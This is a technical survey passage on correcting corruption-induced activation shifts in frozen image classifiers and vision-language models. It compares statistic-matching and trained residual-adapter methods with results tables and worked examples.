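Ma, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment*, apply this at every block of a network. Their method, PEA, stores the clean mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of each block, about 30 megabytes for a medium-sized vision transformer called ViT-Base. With activations $F$ as rows and test statistics $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$, the aligned activations are

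$$Y = (F-\mu_t)\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}+\mu_s.$$

The covariances don't determine this formula uniquely, because inserting a rotation between its two matrix factors would match them equally well. This is the same ambiguity that arises with unpaired data. PEA's formula is the case with no rotation.

PEA passes each batch through the network twice. In the first pass, it measures the drift at each block $l$ as the distance between the clean and test means plus the distance between the clean and test variances. It then rescales the drifts into weights $w_l$, from 0 for the least affected block to 1 for the most affected. In the second pass, each block outputs the blend $(1-w_l)F + w_l Y$. The test statistics are exponential moving averages over batches, so older batches count less. If the network's predictions suddenly become much less confident, PEA restarts the averages from the current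 batch.

Ma and colleagues motivate all this with pictures in which fog appears to move, resize and rotate the cloud of activations. They made the pictures with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page. It doesn't reliably preserve spread or orientation, so the pictures are weak evidence. The accuracy figures say more. Here are some of the results for NEO and PEA on ViT-Base, in per cent:

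| Corruption | Before NEO | After NEO | Before PEA | After PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 57.0 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Glass blur | 35.3 | 37.9 | 35.6 | 50.4 |
| Fog | 65.8 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Contrast | 32.6 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 63.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 45.8 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 69.9 |
| JPEG compression | 67.9 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 55.6 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 64.5 |

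The two columns of results come from separate papers. PEA processed the corruptions one after another in a single stream without a reset, while NEO used 512 images of each. PEA also uses clean statistics and edits every block, so its larger gain can't be attributed to correlations alone. Averaging predictions over several cropped, flipped or rotated copies of each image raised PEA's result to 66.5%. Neither method helps much with Gaussian noise.

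### Matching whole distributions

Means and covariances describe a Gaussian completely, but activations are often far from Gaussian. After a ReLU, for example, many are exactly zero. Two methods from 2021 were designed to match the full shape of the activation distribution.

Fuchs and colleagues correct a layer's activations one image at a time. They take the activations across all channels and positions, subtract their mean and sort them. The target is a sorted list of the same length, whose $i$-th entry is the average $i$-th smallest value over the training images. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two lists depends only on the differences between values of equal rank, so replacing each activation with the target value of the same rank reduces the distance to zero. For example, if the centred activations are 2, −2 and 0 and the target list is −1, 0, 1, the activations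 become 1, −1 and 0.

A full correction of this kind could destroy useful structure in the image. The algorithm therefore alternates a step toward the target with a step back toward the original activations, usually for only one or two rounds. It works through the network from the first layer up and leaves zero activations unchanged, because changing them reduced performance.

On CIFAR-10 with 19 corruptions, matching activations to clean statistics by rank raised the average accuracy of a network with batch normalisation from 73.0% to 76.3%, recovering 18% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.7% to 90.5%. Networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, scored 77.9% without the correction and 77.8% with it. On ImageNet-C the gain was about one point for every type of normalisation, while sorting the activations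 raised the time per image from 0.1 to 12 milliseconds. The limited benefit makes sense because matching by rank changes the activations' values but not their order, so if noise raises one unit's activation above another's, the two stay in the wrong order.

The other method, Bottom-Up Feature Restoration (BUFR), is a form of retraining by the definitions used so far, but it changes the network's weights to restore the clean activation distribution. Eastwood and colleagues designed it for what they call measurement shift, in which the scene is the same but the instrument has changed, as with a new microscope or camera. The old features are still the right ones, but the network has to extract them from the new images. The method is not meant for cases in which the categories look different, such as a dataset with a different definition of a desk chair.

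Before deployment, BUFR stores a histogram of each feature that the final classifier uses and of each class score. The histograms are soft, so a value near the border between two bins counts partly toward both. This makes the counts change smoothly with the network's weights, which allows training by gradient descent. After deployment, BUFR trains the layers below the classifier to make the new histograms match the stored ones. The loss for each feature is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Training starts with the first block and adds the later blocks one by one, because a change in brightness or blur should require new low-level filters but leave the rest of the network usable.

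Eastwood and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters in 47 classes with a range of synthetic shifts. Because they had clean and shifted versions of the same characters, they could also measure how far the restored features were from the clean ones. Accuracy on clean characters was 89.4%.

| What the method matches | Accuracy, all shifts | Accuracy, hardest shift | Distance from clean features |
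|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.5% | 3.8% | 3.2 |
| Batch-normalisation statistics, re-estimated | 46.2% | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| Mean and variance of each feature | 51.8% | 4.8% | 2.9 |
| Means and full covariance | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.0 |
| Histograms, training all layers together | 74.4% | 15.3% | 1.8 |
| Histograms, training bottom-up (BUFR) | 86.1% | 84.6% | 1.2 |

The low figure in the second row is expected, because the hardest shift is defined as the one on which batch-normalisation re-estimation did worst. The table supports Ma and colleagues on correlations, since matching covariances as well as means and variances adds 16 points. Yet the last two rows match the same statistics and differ only in the order of training, which raises accuracy on the hardest shift from 15.3% to 84.6%. Presumably many settings of the weights reproduce the histograms but most of them do not restore the features.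 Keeping the later layers intact for as long as possible seems to favour the settings that do restore them.

BUFR also reached 89.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10, a recovered fraction of 0.84. On the tissue images it reached 89.7%, and methods that train the network to be more confident did equally well. With five images per class from the new hospitals, it reached 84.5%, compared with 82.6% for batch-normalisation re-estimation. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that matching each feature's histogram guarantees the right joint distribution only if the features are independent. They also chose settings using labelled validation images from the new domain, which a real operator would rarely have.

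### When the test batch is too small

Every batch-based method assumes that the test images differ from the training images only because of the corruption, but a small batch can also differ a lot by chance. For a coordinate with standard deviation 1, the mean of 64 independent values is typically off by about 0.13, and the mean of four by 0.5.

Covariances are much more demanding. ViT-Base has 768 coordinates per activation, so a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Whitening divides by the square roots of the variances along different directions, and if it underestimates a small variance, it magnifies that direction too much. Ma and colleagues found exactly this sort of fragility when they assembled PEA piece by piece on ImageNet-C:

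| Version of PEA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% |
| Whitening and colouring, batches of 64 | 25.2% |
| With drift weighting | 52.9% |
| With drift weighting and moving averages | 64.5% |

Fully aligning activations with the clean statistics, using estimates from single batches, lowered accuracy by 30 points. Drift weighting recovered most of that loss, but the network was still less accurate than with no repair. The method helped only when it used moving averages. With moving averages and the extra image copies, batches of four reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for batches of 64.

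When data is scarce, a layer with a poor estimate can appear to have drifted far, and drift weighting then corrects it at full strength. In adapting the rule to the affine map, Piórczyński and colleagues multiplied each layer's weight by $n/(n+B)$, where $n$ is the number of images behind the estimate and $B$ is the batch size. With batches of 16, the factor is 0.5 after the first batch and 0.9 after nine.

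NEO estimates only a mean and weights all past images equally, so it needs much less data. Murphy and colleagues report a gain of 1.5 points on other images after adapting to a single one. However, NEO updates its average before subtracting it, so if the first batch contains one image, the average equals that image's embedding. Subtracting it leaves a vector of zeros, and the classifier gives the same answer for that first image whatever it shows.

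### When the test batch has a different class mix

A larger batch does not help if it is unrepresentative. The earlier coordinate is centred on −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. If its standard deviation is 0.2 within each class and the classes are equally common, its overall mean is 0 and its overall standard deviation is about 1.02.

An uncorrupted batch that contains only dogs has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so the affine map is $T(x) = 5.1(x-1)$. A dog at 1.1 moves to 0.51 and keeps its label, but a dog at 0.9 moves to −0.51 and is classified as a cat. The network classified essentially every image correctly before the repair, and about half of them afterwards. The batch mean differs from the clean mean because every image is a dog, and the map removes that difference as if it were corruption. Subtracting the mean alone causes the same errors.

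Less extreme mixes do less harm. With 90% dogs and 10% cats, the batch mean is 0.8, so the map causes dogs below 0.8, about 16% of all dogs, to be misclassified as cats. More flexible methods have the same problem. A method that matched the full clean distribution would have to move half of an all-dog batch to the cat cluster, because half of the clean data lies there.

In the closest experiment, Murphy and colleagues adapted NEO to 50 corrupted images of one ImageNet class. Accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than 3 points, which they take as a sign of robustness to unbalanced classes. But neural collapse predicts that this adaptation wouldn't harm those 999 classes. Under neural collapse, the class centres are evenly spread, so subtracting one centre lowers that class's score and raises all the others by the same amount, leaving the ranking among the other classes unchanged.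 The adaptation would harm accuracy on images of the class used for it, which the test leaves out.

Drift weighting doesn't solve this either. It measures how far the statistics have moved, and an all-dog batch moves them whether or not anything is wrong with the images. Because PEA rescales the drifts from 0 to 1, the block with the largest drift always gets the full correction, even if every image is clean. A running average helps if the class mix evens out over time, but not if the mix stays skewed, as it would for a camera installed at a kennel.

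Other designs reduce the dependence on the mix of test images. Fuchs and colleagues take their statistics from one image at a time, so the other images in the batch have no influence. The distribution within a single channel depends too much on what the image shows, so they pool all the channels of a layer, which makes the correction coarse. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes, and updates the means as test data arrives. More dog images then improve the estimate of the dog mean without pulling the cat mean toward it.

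The test images are unlabelled, so a method that tracks classes has to guess each image's class, and corruption makes the guesses worse. Murphy and colleagues object to class centres for this reason, and also because each centre is estimated from only a small share of the images. In their measurements, even true class labels added little. Correcting for each class's shift as well as the shift shared by all classes raised the cosine similarity to clean embeddings from 0.51 to 0.64, but made the lengths of the vectors less accurate.

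A mixture of corruptions also breaks the same assumption. If corruption shifts a coordinate by +2 in half of the images and by −2 in the other half, the mean stays at 0 and centring does nothing. A single shared correction can still help with a mixture, though less than with one corruption at a time. Ma and colleagues shuffled all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into one stream. With a ResNet-50, PEA reached 47.4% accuracy on this stream, compared with 53.9% when the corruptions came one at a time and 33.5% without adaptation.

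## Why does a shared correction help a classifier but not a multimodal language model?

The classifiers in the last section use one vector per image, while a multimodal language model, which generates text answers to questions about images, uses hundreds. Its vision encoder computes an activation for each image patch, and a projector converts these activations into image tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process along with the question. In October 2026, Piórczyński and colleagues tested whether matching clean statistics also repairs these tokens. The correction recovered about a tenth of the lost accuracy, and they spent most of the study investigating why.

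### The test

The experiment used three small models, InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B, which have two to four billion parameters. The models answered 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world photographs from the RealWorldQA benchmark, under each of the 15 common corruptions at severity 5.

The main repair was the affine map, which restores each coordinate's clean mean and spread. It was applied to the output of one encoder block, between a third and halfway through the encoder. The researchers stored the clean statistics in advance and estimated the corrupted ones from the test images as they arrived. They used a separate mean and spread for each token position. The table gives averages over the 15 corruptions, in percentage points.

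| | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to corruption | 8.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| Regained by the affine map | 0.87 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| Regained with statistics from the full test set | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Regained with one mean and spread for all positions | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Correcting several layers at once reduced accuracy sharply at first, while the estimates were still poor, and accuracy ended up roughly where it had started. Weighting the layers by their drift, as PEA does, avoided the early drop and produced a small gain.

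Reduced contrast is a partial exception. It changes the whole image in a similar way, so a shared map should handle it well. Applying the affine map to the projector's output in Qwen2.5-VL-3B recovered 2.7 points, or 16% of the drop, which was the largest gain for any corruption and model at that site. But the same map lowered the score by 0.8 points on InternVL3-2B and made no difference on Ovis2-4B.

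### Was the method too weak?

The gain could be only one point because the map was badly estimated or too simple. Fitting the map offline on the full test set (third row of the table) gave almost the same gains as estimating it on the fly, so estimating it from more test images would not have helped.

To test the map itself, Piórczyński and colleagues tried more flexible maps and trained some of them on paired data, which a deployed system wouldn't have. They used 500 images for the paired training and the other 265 for testing. Each map applied the same function to every token, using only that token's activation.

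- **Full covariance.** Whitening and colouring stayed within one standard error of the affine map, although matching covariances had helped in Eastwood and colleagues' test.
- **Ridge regression on paired tokens.** This lowered accuracy at most layers.
- **A two-layer neural network trained on paired tokens.** At its best layer, it regained 0.50 of 5.8 points on InternVL3-2B, 3.25 of 15.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.54 of 10.7 on Ovis2-4B. The recovered fractions are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.24. (The losses differ from the table because these are only the 265 test images.)

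Ridge regression did harm even though it was trained on the correct targets. The study attributes this to the shrinkage described earlier, which smooths out any detail the corrupted token doesn't predict.

For example, suppose one coordinate carries coarse content with a clean variance of 9, and another carries fine detail with a clean variance of 1. Corruption adds noise of variance 4 to both. The best linear map multiplies the coarse coordinate by 0.69 and the fine one by 0.2, which cuts the expected squared error from 8 to about 3.6. But the standard deviation of the fine coordinate is now about 0.45, less than half its clean value, and the answer to a question may depend on that detail.

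Li, Xiao and colleagues report the same problem on a larger scale in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*. They trained several kinds of correction on 75,000 image pairs to minimise squared distance alone. This brought the activations closer to the clean ones but made the models' answers worse.

Piórczyński and colleagues conclude from the two-layer network's failure that undoing a token's shift requires information from the rest of the image, not just from that token. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't quite establish it. The network was trained to predict clean tokens from only 500 images, which encourages flattening unpredictable detail, as in ridge regression. A map trained to produce the right answers might recover more from the same tokens.

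They also looked at two alternatives to editing activations. One was to add a prompt saying that the image might be degraded and instructing the models to rely on shape, size and context. With this prompt, average accuracy rose on one model and fell on two, by half a point or less in each case.

The other alternative comes from test-time adaptation, where many methods train a classifier to be more confident, on the assumption that confident answers are usually right. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 68% of the time on clean images and 59% under Gaussian noise, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The researchers didn't run a confidence-based method, but such a weak relationship gives one little guidance. Option A also means something different in every question, whereas a classifier's outputs keep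 their meaning from image to image.

### Splitting the shift into parts

The rest of the explanation concerns the shift itself. Let $\delta_{it}$ be the activation shift of token $t$ in image $i$, for $N$ images with $T$ tokens each. Let $\mu$ be the average shift over all tokens of all images, $\mu_t$ the average at position $t$, and $m_i$ the average within image $i$. The total squared shift, $\sum_{i,t}\|\delta_{it}\|^2$, is then exactly the sum of four parts:

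- global: $G = NT\|\mu\|^2$
- position-specific: $P = N\sum_t\|\mu_t-\mu\|^2$
- sample-specific: $S = T\sum_i\|m_i-\mu\|^2$
- residual: $R = \sum_{i,t}\|r_{it}\|^2$, where $r_{it} = (\delta_{it}-\mu) - (\mu_t-\mu) - (m_i-\mu)$

Subtracting one vector from every token can remove the global part. Using a different vector for each position also removes the position-specific part, and using a different vector for each image removes the sample-specific part. The residual is the variation between tokens that remains after these subtractions.

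Take two images with two tokens each and one-dimensional shifts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Image 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The total squared shift is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Subtracting the global average of 1 leaves shifts of (2, −2) and (−2, 2), whose squares total 16, so a global correction removes 4 of the 20 units. The shift also averages 1 at each position and in each image, so the position-specific and sample-specific parts are zero and the other 16 units are all residual. But a classifier that averages the two tokens receives a shift of 1 for each image, and subtracting 1 removes all of it. After the same correction, a language model that reads the tokens separately still receives four values that are each off by 2.

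If both images had shifted by (3, −1), a separate correction for each position would have removed all 20 units. With real corruptions, however, the residual made up the large majority of the squared shift in all three encoders, at every layer that Piórczyński and colleagues measured. The global part was modest in the first blocks and almost vanished in later ones. Even at a favourable early block it reached at most 30%, and it was sizeable only for noise and reduced contrast. The shifts from elastic distortion, JPEG compression and motion blur were almost entirely residual.

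A handful of shared vectors wouldn't do much better than one, because in the deeper layers the shifts for different images were nearly at right angles to each other and together spread over almost every direction.

The study presents these shares as limits on what a correction can remove "whatever its estimator". The limits hold for subtracting fixed vectors, but not for maps that depend on the token. In the earlier Gaussian example, the noise averages to zero, so the global part is zero, but dividing each corrupted value by 2 still halves the squared error. The limits on more flexible maps come from the experiments with ridge regression and the two-layer network, not from the decomposition.

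### What averaging hides

The residual sums to zero over the tokens of each image, so averaging the tokens removes it. Only the global and sample-specific parts are left, and in the averaged activations the global part was larger at almost every layer of all three models.

Averaging can cause this reversal even when the shared shift is much smaller than the variation between tokens. Suppose each token's shift is a shared 1 plus an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 20. The shared part then accounts for about 5% of the expected squared shift of a single token. If a classifier averages 256 tokens, the variance of the random part falls to about 0.08, and the shared part accounts for about 93% of the expected squared shift of the average.

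The single embedding that NEO corrects also shifts in similar ways across images. Murphy and colleagues identified the coordinate of each image's embedding that corruption changed most. Under reduced contrast, this coordinate was one of the same small set, fewer than 20 of the 768, for 95% of the images.

Piórczyński and colleagues then compared a classifier and the language model at the same place in the same models. They averaged the projector's output over all image tokens and trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise five types of scene, including "night drive" and "urban intersection". RealWorldQA has no scene labels, so they made some by clustering the clean activations and inspecting a few images from each cluster.

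The probe classified an average of 94.5% of clean images and 57.6% of corrupted ones correctly across models and corruptions. Applying the affine map to the averaged activations raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 84.0%, a recovered fraction of 0.72, and accuracy improved for all 45 combinations of model and corruption. The researchers then fitted a map of the same form to the individual image tokens and had the language models answer the questions. The recovered fractions were −0.04, 0.04 and −0.01.

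The contrast was largest under noise, where the probe regained 82% of the accuracy it had lost, while the language models' accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +1.4 points.

The probe's absolute accuracy is too high because the clustering that defined the labels included the test images. The paper points this out and argues that it does not change the direction of the result. The tests also differ in their tasks. Scene type is coarse information that many patches share, whereas a question may depend on one small object. Some of the gap between 0.72 and zero may therefore be due to the probe's easier task rather than the averaging.

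### How much of the representation needs repair?

Replacing every image token at one layer with its clean version restores the clean answers by construction. To measure the effect of a partial repair, Piórczyński and colleagues moved each token part of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one. They tested this on 200 questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B under heavy Gaussian noise, at three encoder blocks and at the projector. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so going halfway regained about half of the lost accuracy.

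This relationship makes the squared-shift figures look even less promising. A token that has moved halfway has lost 75% of its squared shift, because the remaining shift is half as long. A global correction removed at most 30% of the squared shift, which is equivalent to moving only 16% of the way. Such a correction would therefore regain roughly 16% of the lost accuracy at best.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether repairing one component would be enough. Each encoder block has an attention branch, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP branch, which processes each token separately. They replaced the output of one branch at a time with its clean version and measured how much of the lost margin between right and wrong answers this restored.

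The MLP in the last block of Ovis2-4B was the only branch that recovered more than about half. It supplies most of that block's output, so patching it is close to replacing the whole block. The most useful sites also differed between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first MLP mattered most for blur and digital corruptions, while in InternVL3-2B the benefit was spread thinly over the middle blocks.

Finally, they replaced random subsets of the last encoder block's output with clean values. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian noise, they had to replace about a third of all patches, or 60% of the coordinates across all patches, to regain half of the lost accuracy. Replacing fewer than 20% of the coordinates had almost no effect. Choosing patches by the size or variability of their clean activations was no better than choosing at random. They conclude that no small subset accounts for the damage.

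For a single question, however, restoring a small subset of tokens can be enough. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens by their effect on the answer, which they calculated by multiplying the change needed to restore each token by the gradient of the log probability of the model's clean-image answer. They used only questions that a model answered correctly on the clean image but wrongly on the degraded one, and counted how many encoder tokens they had to restore to get half the benefit of restoring all of them.

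| Model | Ranked by effect on the answer | Ranked by size of gradient alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 25.3 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 11.1 | 150.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 45.2 | 199.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 14.8 | 89.4 |

The random-order results agree fairly well with the earlier study. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so 126.5 is 22% of them. The studies differ on whether any rule can find a much smaller set, but a rule that takes the question into account appears to do so. Corruption damages nearly all the tokens, but a question about one object depends mainly on a few of them.

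That doesn't yet give a usable repair. Ranking tokens by effect requires both the clean tokens and the clean-image answer, and ranking them by gradient alone still requires the answer. The repair would also need a source of clean values for the chosen tokens.

Bhutani and colleagues also found that image tokens have to be repaired early. In seven models, they restored all the image tokens at different depths of the language model. This brought back 92–100% of the lost answers at the first layer, but only 0–2% at the deepest layer tested. The benefit had halved by about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. By the deepest layer, the answers depended on the text tokens instead, and restoring those brought back 99–100%.

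Linear probes trained on five of the models kept 79–89% of their clean accuracy on the degraded image tokens at the deepest layer. As with the scene types, a simple classifier could still read the information, even though repairing the tokens could no longer make the model use it in its answer.

### Corrections that depend on the image

Piórczyński and colleagues tested only corrections that apply the same map to every image and correct each token without using the image's other tokens. They name this as a limitation, along with the study's small scale. All three models use language models from the Qwen2.5 family, and the questions come from one multiple-choice benchmark. The corruptions were synthetic, had a single severity, and were applied one at a time. The corrections were applied only in the vision encoder and projector.

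These results are evidence against shared maps that work token by token. This study did not test a map that uses the whole image to correct each token, and larger models could respond differently, so repairing activations could still work in multimodal models.

There is some evidence that information from the whole image helps, although this evidence comes from restoring pixels. Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy images with a version of the image-restoration network Restormer trained to remove Gaussian noise. Of the errors that restoring the clean image tokens could fix, Restormer fixed 57% for LLaVA-1.5 and 70% for Qwen2-VL. These figures don't account for any correct answers that the cleaning made wrong.

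Restormer did much worse in a captioning test in *ClipTTT* (Nath, Das and colleagues, 2026). Under Gaussian noise, it raised the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 16.4% to 24.4%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and noise levels differed, but they show that cleaner images are not reliably better input for a language model.

Nath and colleagues adapt the model to each image separately. The model generates 16 captions, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, selects the best fit. They then train a small set of added weights to reproduce that caption, and repeat the process with new captions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, under the same 15 corruptions at severity 5, this lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 55.6% to 47.9%.

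This is retraining rather than activation repair, but it shows that an image-specific adjustment can improve the output without any clean images. However, the adjustment may not be undoing the corruption. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 56.8% to 48.0% under changed brightness, slightly more than the average improvement, even though changed brightness did little harm in the question-answering study. So some of the gain is probably a general reduction in invented objects.

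## How do small trained modules correct the activations of a frozen network?

Matching statistics moves every activation by a fixed rule computed from a few means and covariances. A small trained network can learn a more flexible rule from examples and can use neighbouring tokens or pixels. The two-layer network that Piórczyński and colleagues trained on 500 images is a small example. The modules below are trained on more data, correct several layers at once or use a different training target.

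### Adding to the activation instead of rebuilding it

Most of these modules are residual corrections. They keep the corrupted activation $\tilde a$ and add a learned change to it:

$$r(\tilde a) = \tilde a + \gamma \odot R(\tilde a).$$

Here $R$ is the small trained network, $\gamma$ holds one scale factor per coordinate, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. Before training, $\gamma$ is zero, so $r(\tilde a) = \tilde a$ and the frozen network gives exactly its original outputs. Training can still begin because the gradient of the loss with respect to $\gamma$ is proportional to $R(\tilde a)$, which is nonzero if $R$ starts with random weights. Once the first step changes $\gamma$, the weights of $R$ receive nonzero gradients too. If the last layer of $R$ also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither $\gamma$ nor $R$ would train.

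A module that rebuilds the whole activation starts with random outputs, so it has to learn to copy everything the corruption left intact before it can improve on leaving the activation unchanged. Copying also takes capacity. A linear module that compresses 768 coordinates to 4 and expands them again has 6,144 weights, compared with 589,824 for a full linear map. If its output replaces the activation, everything outside a four-dimensional subspace is lost, but a residual correction adds that output to the original activation and so changes it only within that subspace.

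The residual form makes learning easier but doesn't change which map minimizes the error. In the earlier Gaussian example, the map with the lowest squared error divides $\tilde a$ by 2, so the best residual correction is $-\tilde a/2$. A residual module trained on squared error therefore shrinks unpredictable detail, as would any other map trained the same way.

*DeepCorrect* (2017) is an early example from image classification. It takes a convolutional network trained on clean photographs, whose filters each scan the image for one pattern, and tests it on images with Gaussian blur or added noise. The method ranks the filters by how much accuracy rises when a filter's output is restored to its correct value, much like the activation patching described earlier. It then adds small stacks of convolutional layers with residual connections to correct the outputs of the top-ranked filters, and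 leaves all other filters unchanged. The paper reports large gains in robustness on ImageNet and three smaller object and scene datasets, and better results than the alternatives it tested.

Such a ranking is useful if a few filters account for most of the damage. In the multimodal encoders of the last section, no small set of patches or coordinates accounted for most of it. Ranking filters by correcting them one at a time can also miss filters that help only in combination, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. The newer methods skip the ranking and correct activations either at every block or where one part of the network passes its output to the next.

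### Protecting clean inputs

An operator usually doesn't know which inputs are corrupted, so the module processes clean ones as well. Suppose an activation coordinate lies between −1 and 1 on clean inputs, and corruption adds 5 to it. Subtracting 5 from every value repairs the corrupted inputs but ruins the clean ones. A gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the correction, can prevent this if it depends on the input. Here it should be near 0 for values below 1 and near 1 for values above 4.

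Gates work less well when the ranges of clean and corrupted values overlap. If clean values lie between -1 and 1 and the corruption adds only 1, corrupted values lie between 0 and 2, and a gate that receives only this coordinate can't distinguish a clean 0.5 from a corrupted 0.5.

The factor $\gamma$ is the same for every input once training ends, so it is not a gate in this sense. But $R$ can have the same effect as a gate if its outputs are near zero on clean activations. Including clean examples in training encourages this, and so does penalizing any change to clean activations.

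### Training toward clean activations

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, add residual corrections to every block of a frozen vision transformer. Their method, Drift-TTA, corrects three linear layers per block. A layer that computes $y = Wx + b$ now outputs

$$y + \alpha\,ABx,$$

where $B$ compresses the input to four numbers, $A$ expands them again and $\alpha$ is a single gate. $A$ starts at zero. For ViT-Base this comes to about 440,000 added weights, roughly half a per cent of the network.

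Training uses paired images. Let $h_l$ be the average activation over the image's tokens after block $l$, and $o$ the vector of class scores. With a superscript $\theta$ for the corrected network, the main loss is

$$\sum_l \|h_l^\theta(x^c)-h_l(x)\|^2 + \|o^\theta(x^c)-o(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the corrupted activations toward the clean ones, and the second pulls the final scores toward the frozen network's outputs on the clean image. Another term, with a weight of 0.05, penalises any change to activations and scores when the input is clean. Because the targets are averages over tokens, the module doesn't have to undo the shift of each token, which is difficult, as described in the last section.

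For each of the 15 common corruptions, Sabour and colleagues trained a separate module without that corruption and then tested the module on it. At test time, they also tuned the 36 gates to make the predictions on each batch more confident, and reset them afterwards. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-100 images at severity 5, in per cent, next to their results for PEA, the covariance-matching method described earlier.

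| Corruption | No repair | PEA | Drift-TTA with tuned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.0 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Shot noise | 42.4 | 64.8 | 78.5 |
| Glass blur | 47.5 | 65.9 | 71.9 |
| Fog | 57.1 | 82.1 | 75.2 |
| Contrast | 44.0 | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| JPEG compression | 57.5 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 61.6 | 75.7 | 78.2 |

The trained correction does best on noise, where matching statistics works least well, and PEA does best on fog and contrast, which change the whole image in a similar way. On ImageNet-C, the trained correction again did better than PEA on Gaussian noise (61.9% compared with 57.7%), but its average was lower (60.7% compared with 64.5%).

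The corruptions left out of training are still similar to some that were included. When Gaussian noise is left out, for example, training still includes shot noise and impulse noise, which look much like it. The results are therefore good evidence that a correction works on corruptions closely resembling those it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it works on less similar ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

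A second version needs no clean images. It further corrupts an already corrupted image in the same way and learns to undo the added corruption. The same correction is then applied to the original corrupted image, in the hope that it will reduce the original corruption too. This usually works, with an average accuracy of 74.9%, but under impulse noise it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%.

In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) apply paired training to sentence embeddings. They replace, delete or mask words in a sentence, embed both versions with the frozen language model BERT, and train a small network to recover the clean embedding from the altered one. The network compresses the embedding from 768 coordinates to 128 and then reconstructs it in full, rather than predicting a residual correction. A second loss pulls the two versions of a sentence together and pushes different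 sentences apart, which stops the network from mapping every sentence to the same point.

When 90% of a sentence's content words were replaced by synonyms, the altered sentence still retrieved the original 91% of the time. When 90% were deleted, the figure fell to 47%, as expected with so little content left. A classifier built for BERT's embeddings cannot use the 128-number code evaluated here, so the code is a more stable embedding but does not repair the frozen system.

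### Closer activations, worse answers

Paired training can also make a model's answers worse, as it did for Li and colleagues' vision-language model in the last section. They tried fine-tuning the whole vision encoder, low-rank corrections like those above, and two larger kinds of adapter. All four did harm, and fine-tuning and the low-rank corrections could severely damage the encoder.

They explain this by comparing corrected and clean activations as groups as well as in pairs. Training on squared distance brought each activation closer to its clean partner but moved the corrected activations as a group further from the clean group. To see how both can happen, suppose a clean coordinate $a$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the corrupted value is $\tilde a = 0.8a + 0.6\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with the same mean and variance. The corrupted values then also have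 mean 0 and variance 1, so the two distributions can match. The best repair for squared error is $0.8\tilde a$. It lowers the squared error from 0.40 to 0.36, but it also lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, so the distributions no longer match.

Their remedy, the manifold-adversarial adapter (MAA), adds a second loss. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish clean activations from corrected ones, while the adapter learns to make them indistinguishable. ("Adversarial" refers to this training setup, not to adversarial perturbations.) In terms of the perception-distortion tradeoff, the second loss makes the corrected activations more natural but increases their squared error somewhat.

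Adapters in every transformer block of the frozen vision encoder add a gated correction that starts at zero. Each adapter has three branches. One mixes information between nearby tokens, one processes each token separately, and one takes the maximum over a neighbourhood. Some training images have damage only on particular objects, because real damage often covers only part of a picture.

On R-Bench, a test of vision-language models on corrupted images, MAA raised the score from 58.79 to 59.39. The simplest adapter, which has only the branch that processes each token separately, reached 59.19 with the discriminator. Removing the discriminator from the full version lowered its scores on corrupted and clean images.

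A gain of 0.6 points is small, but there may be little room for improvement, since the simple adapter scored 60.12 on the clean reference images, less than a point above its score on the corrupted ones. MAA adds 17 milliseconds per image. Cleaning the image first lowered the scores and brought the total time to nearly a second, about five times that of the unmodified model. Li and colleagues report no loss on clean images or on general benchmarks.

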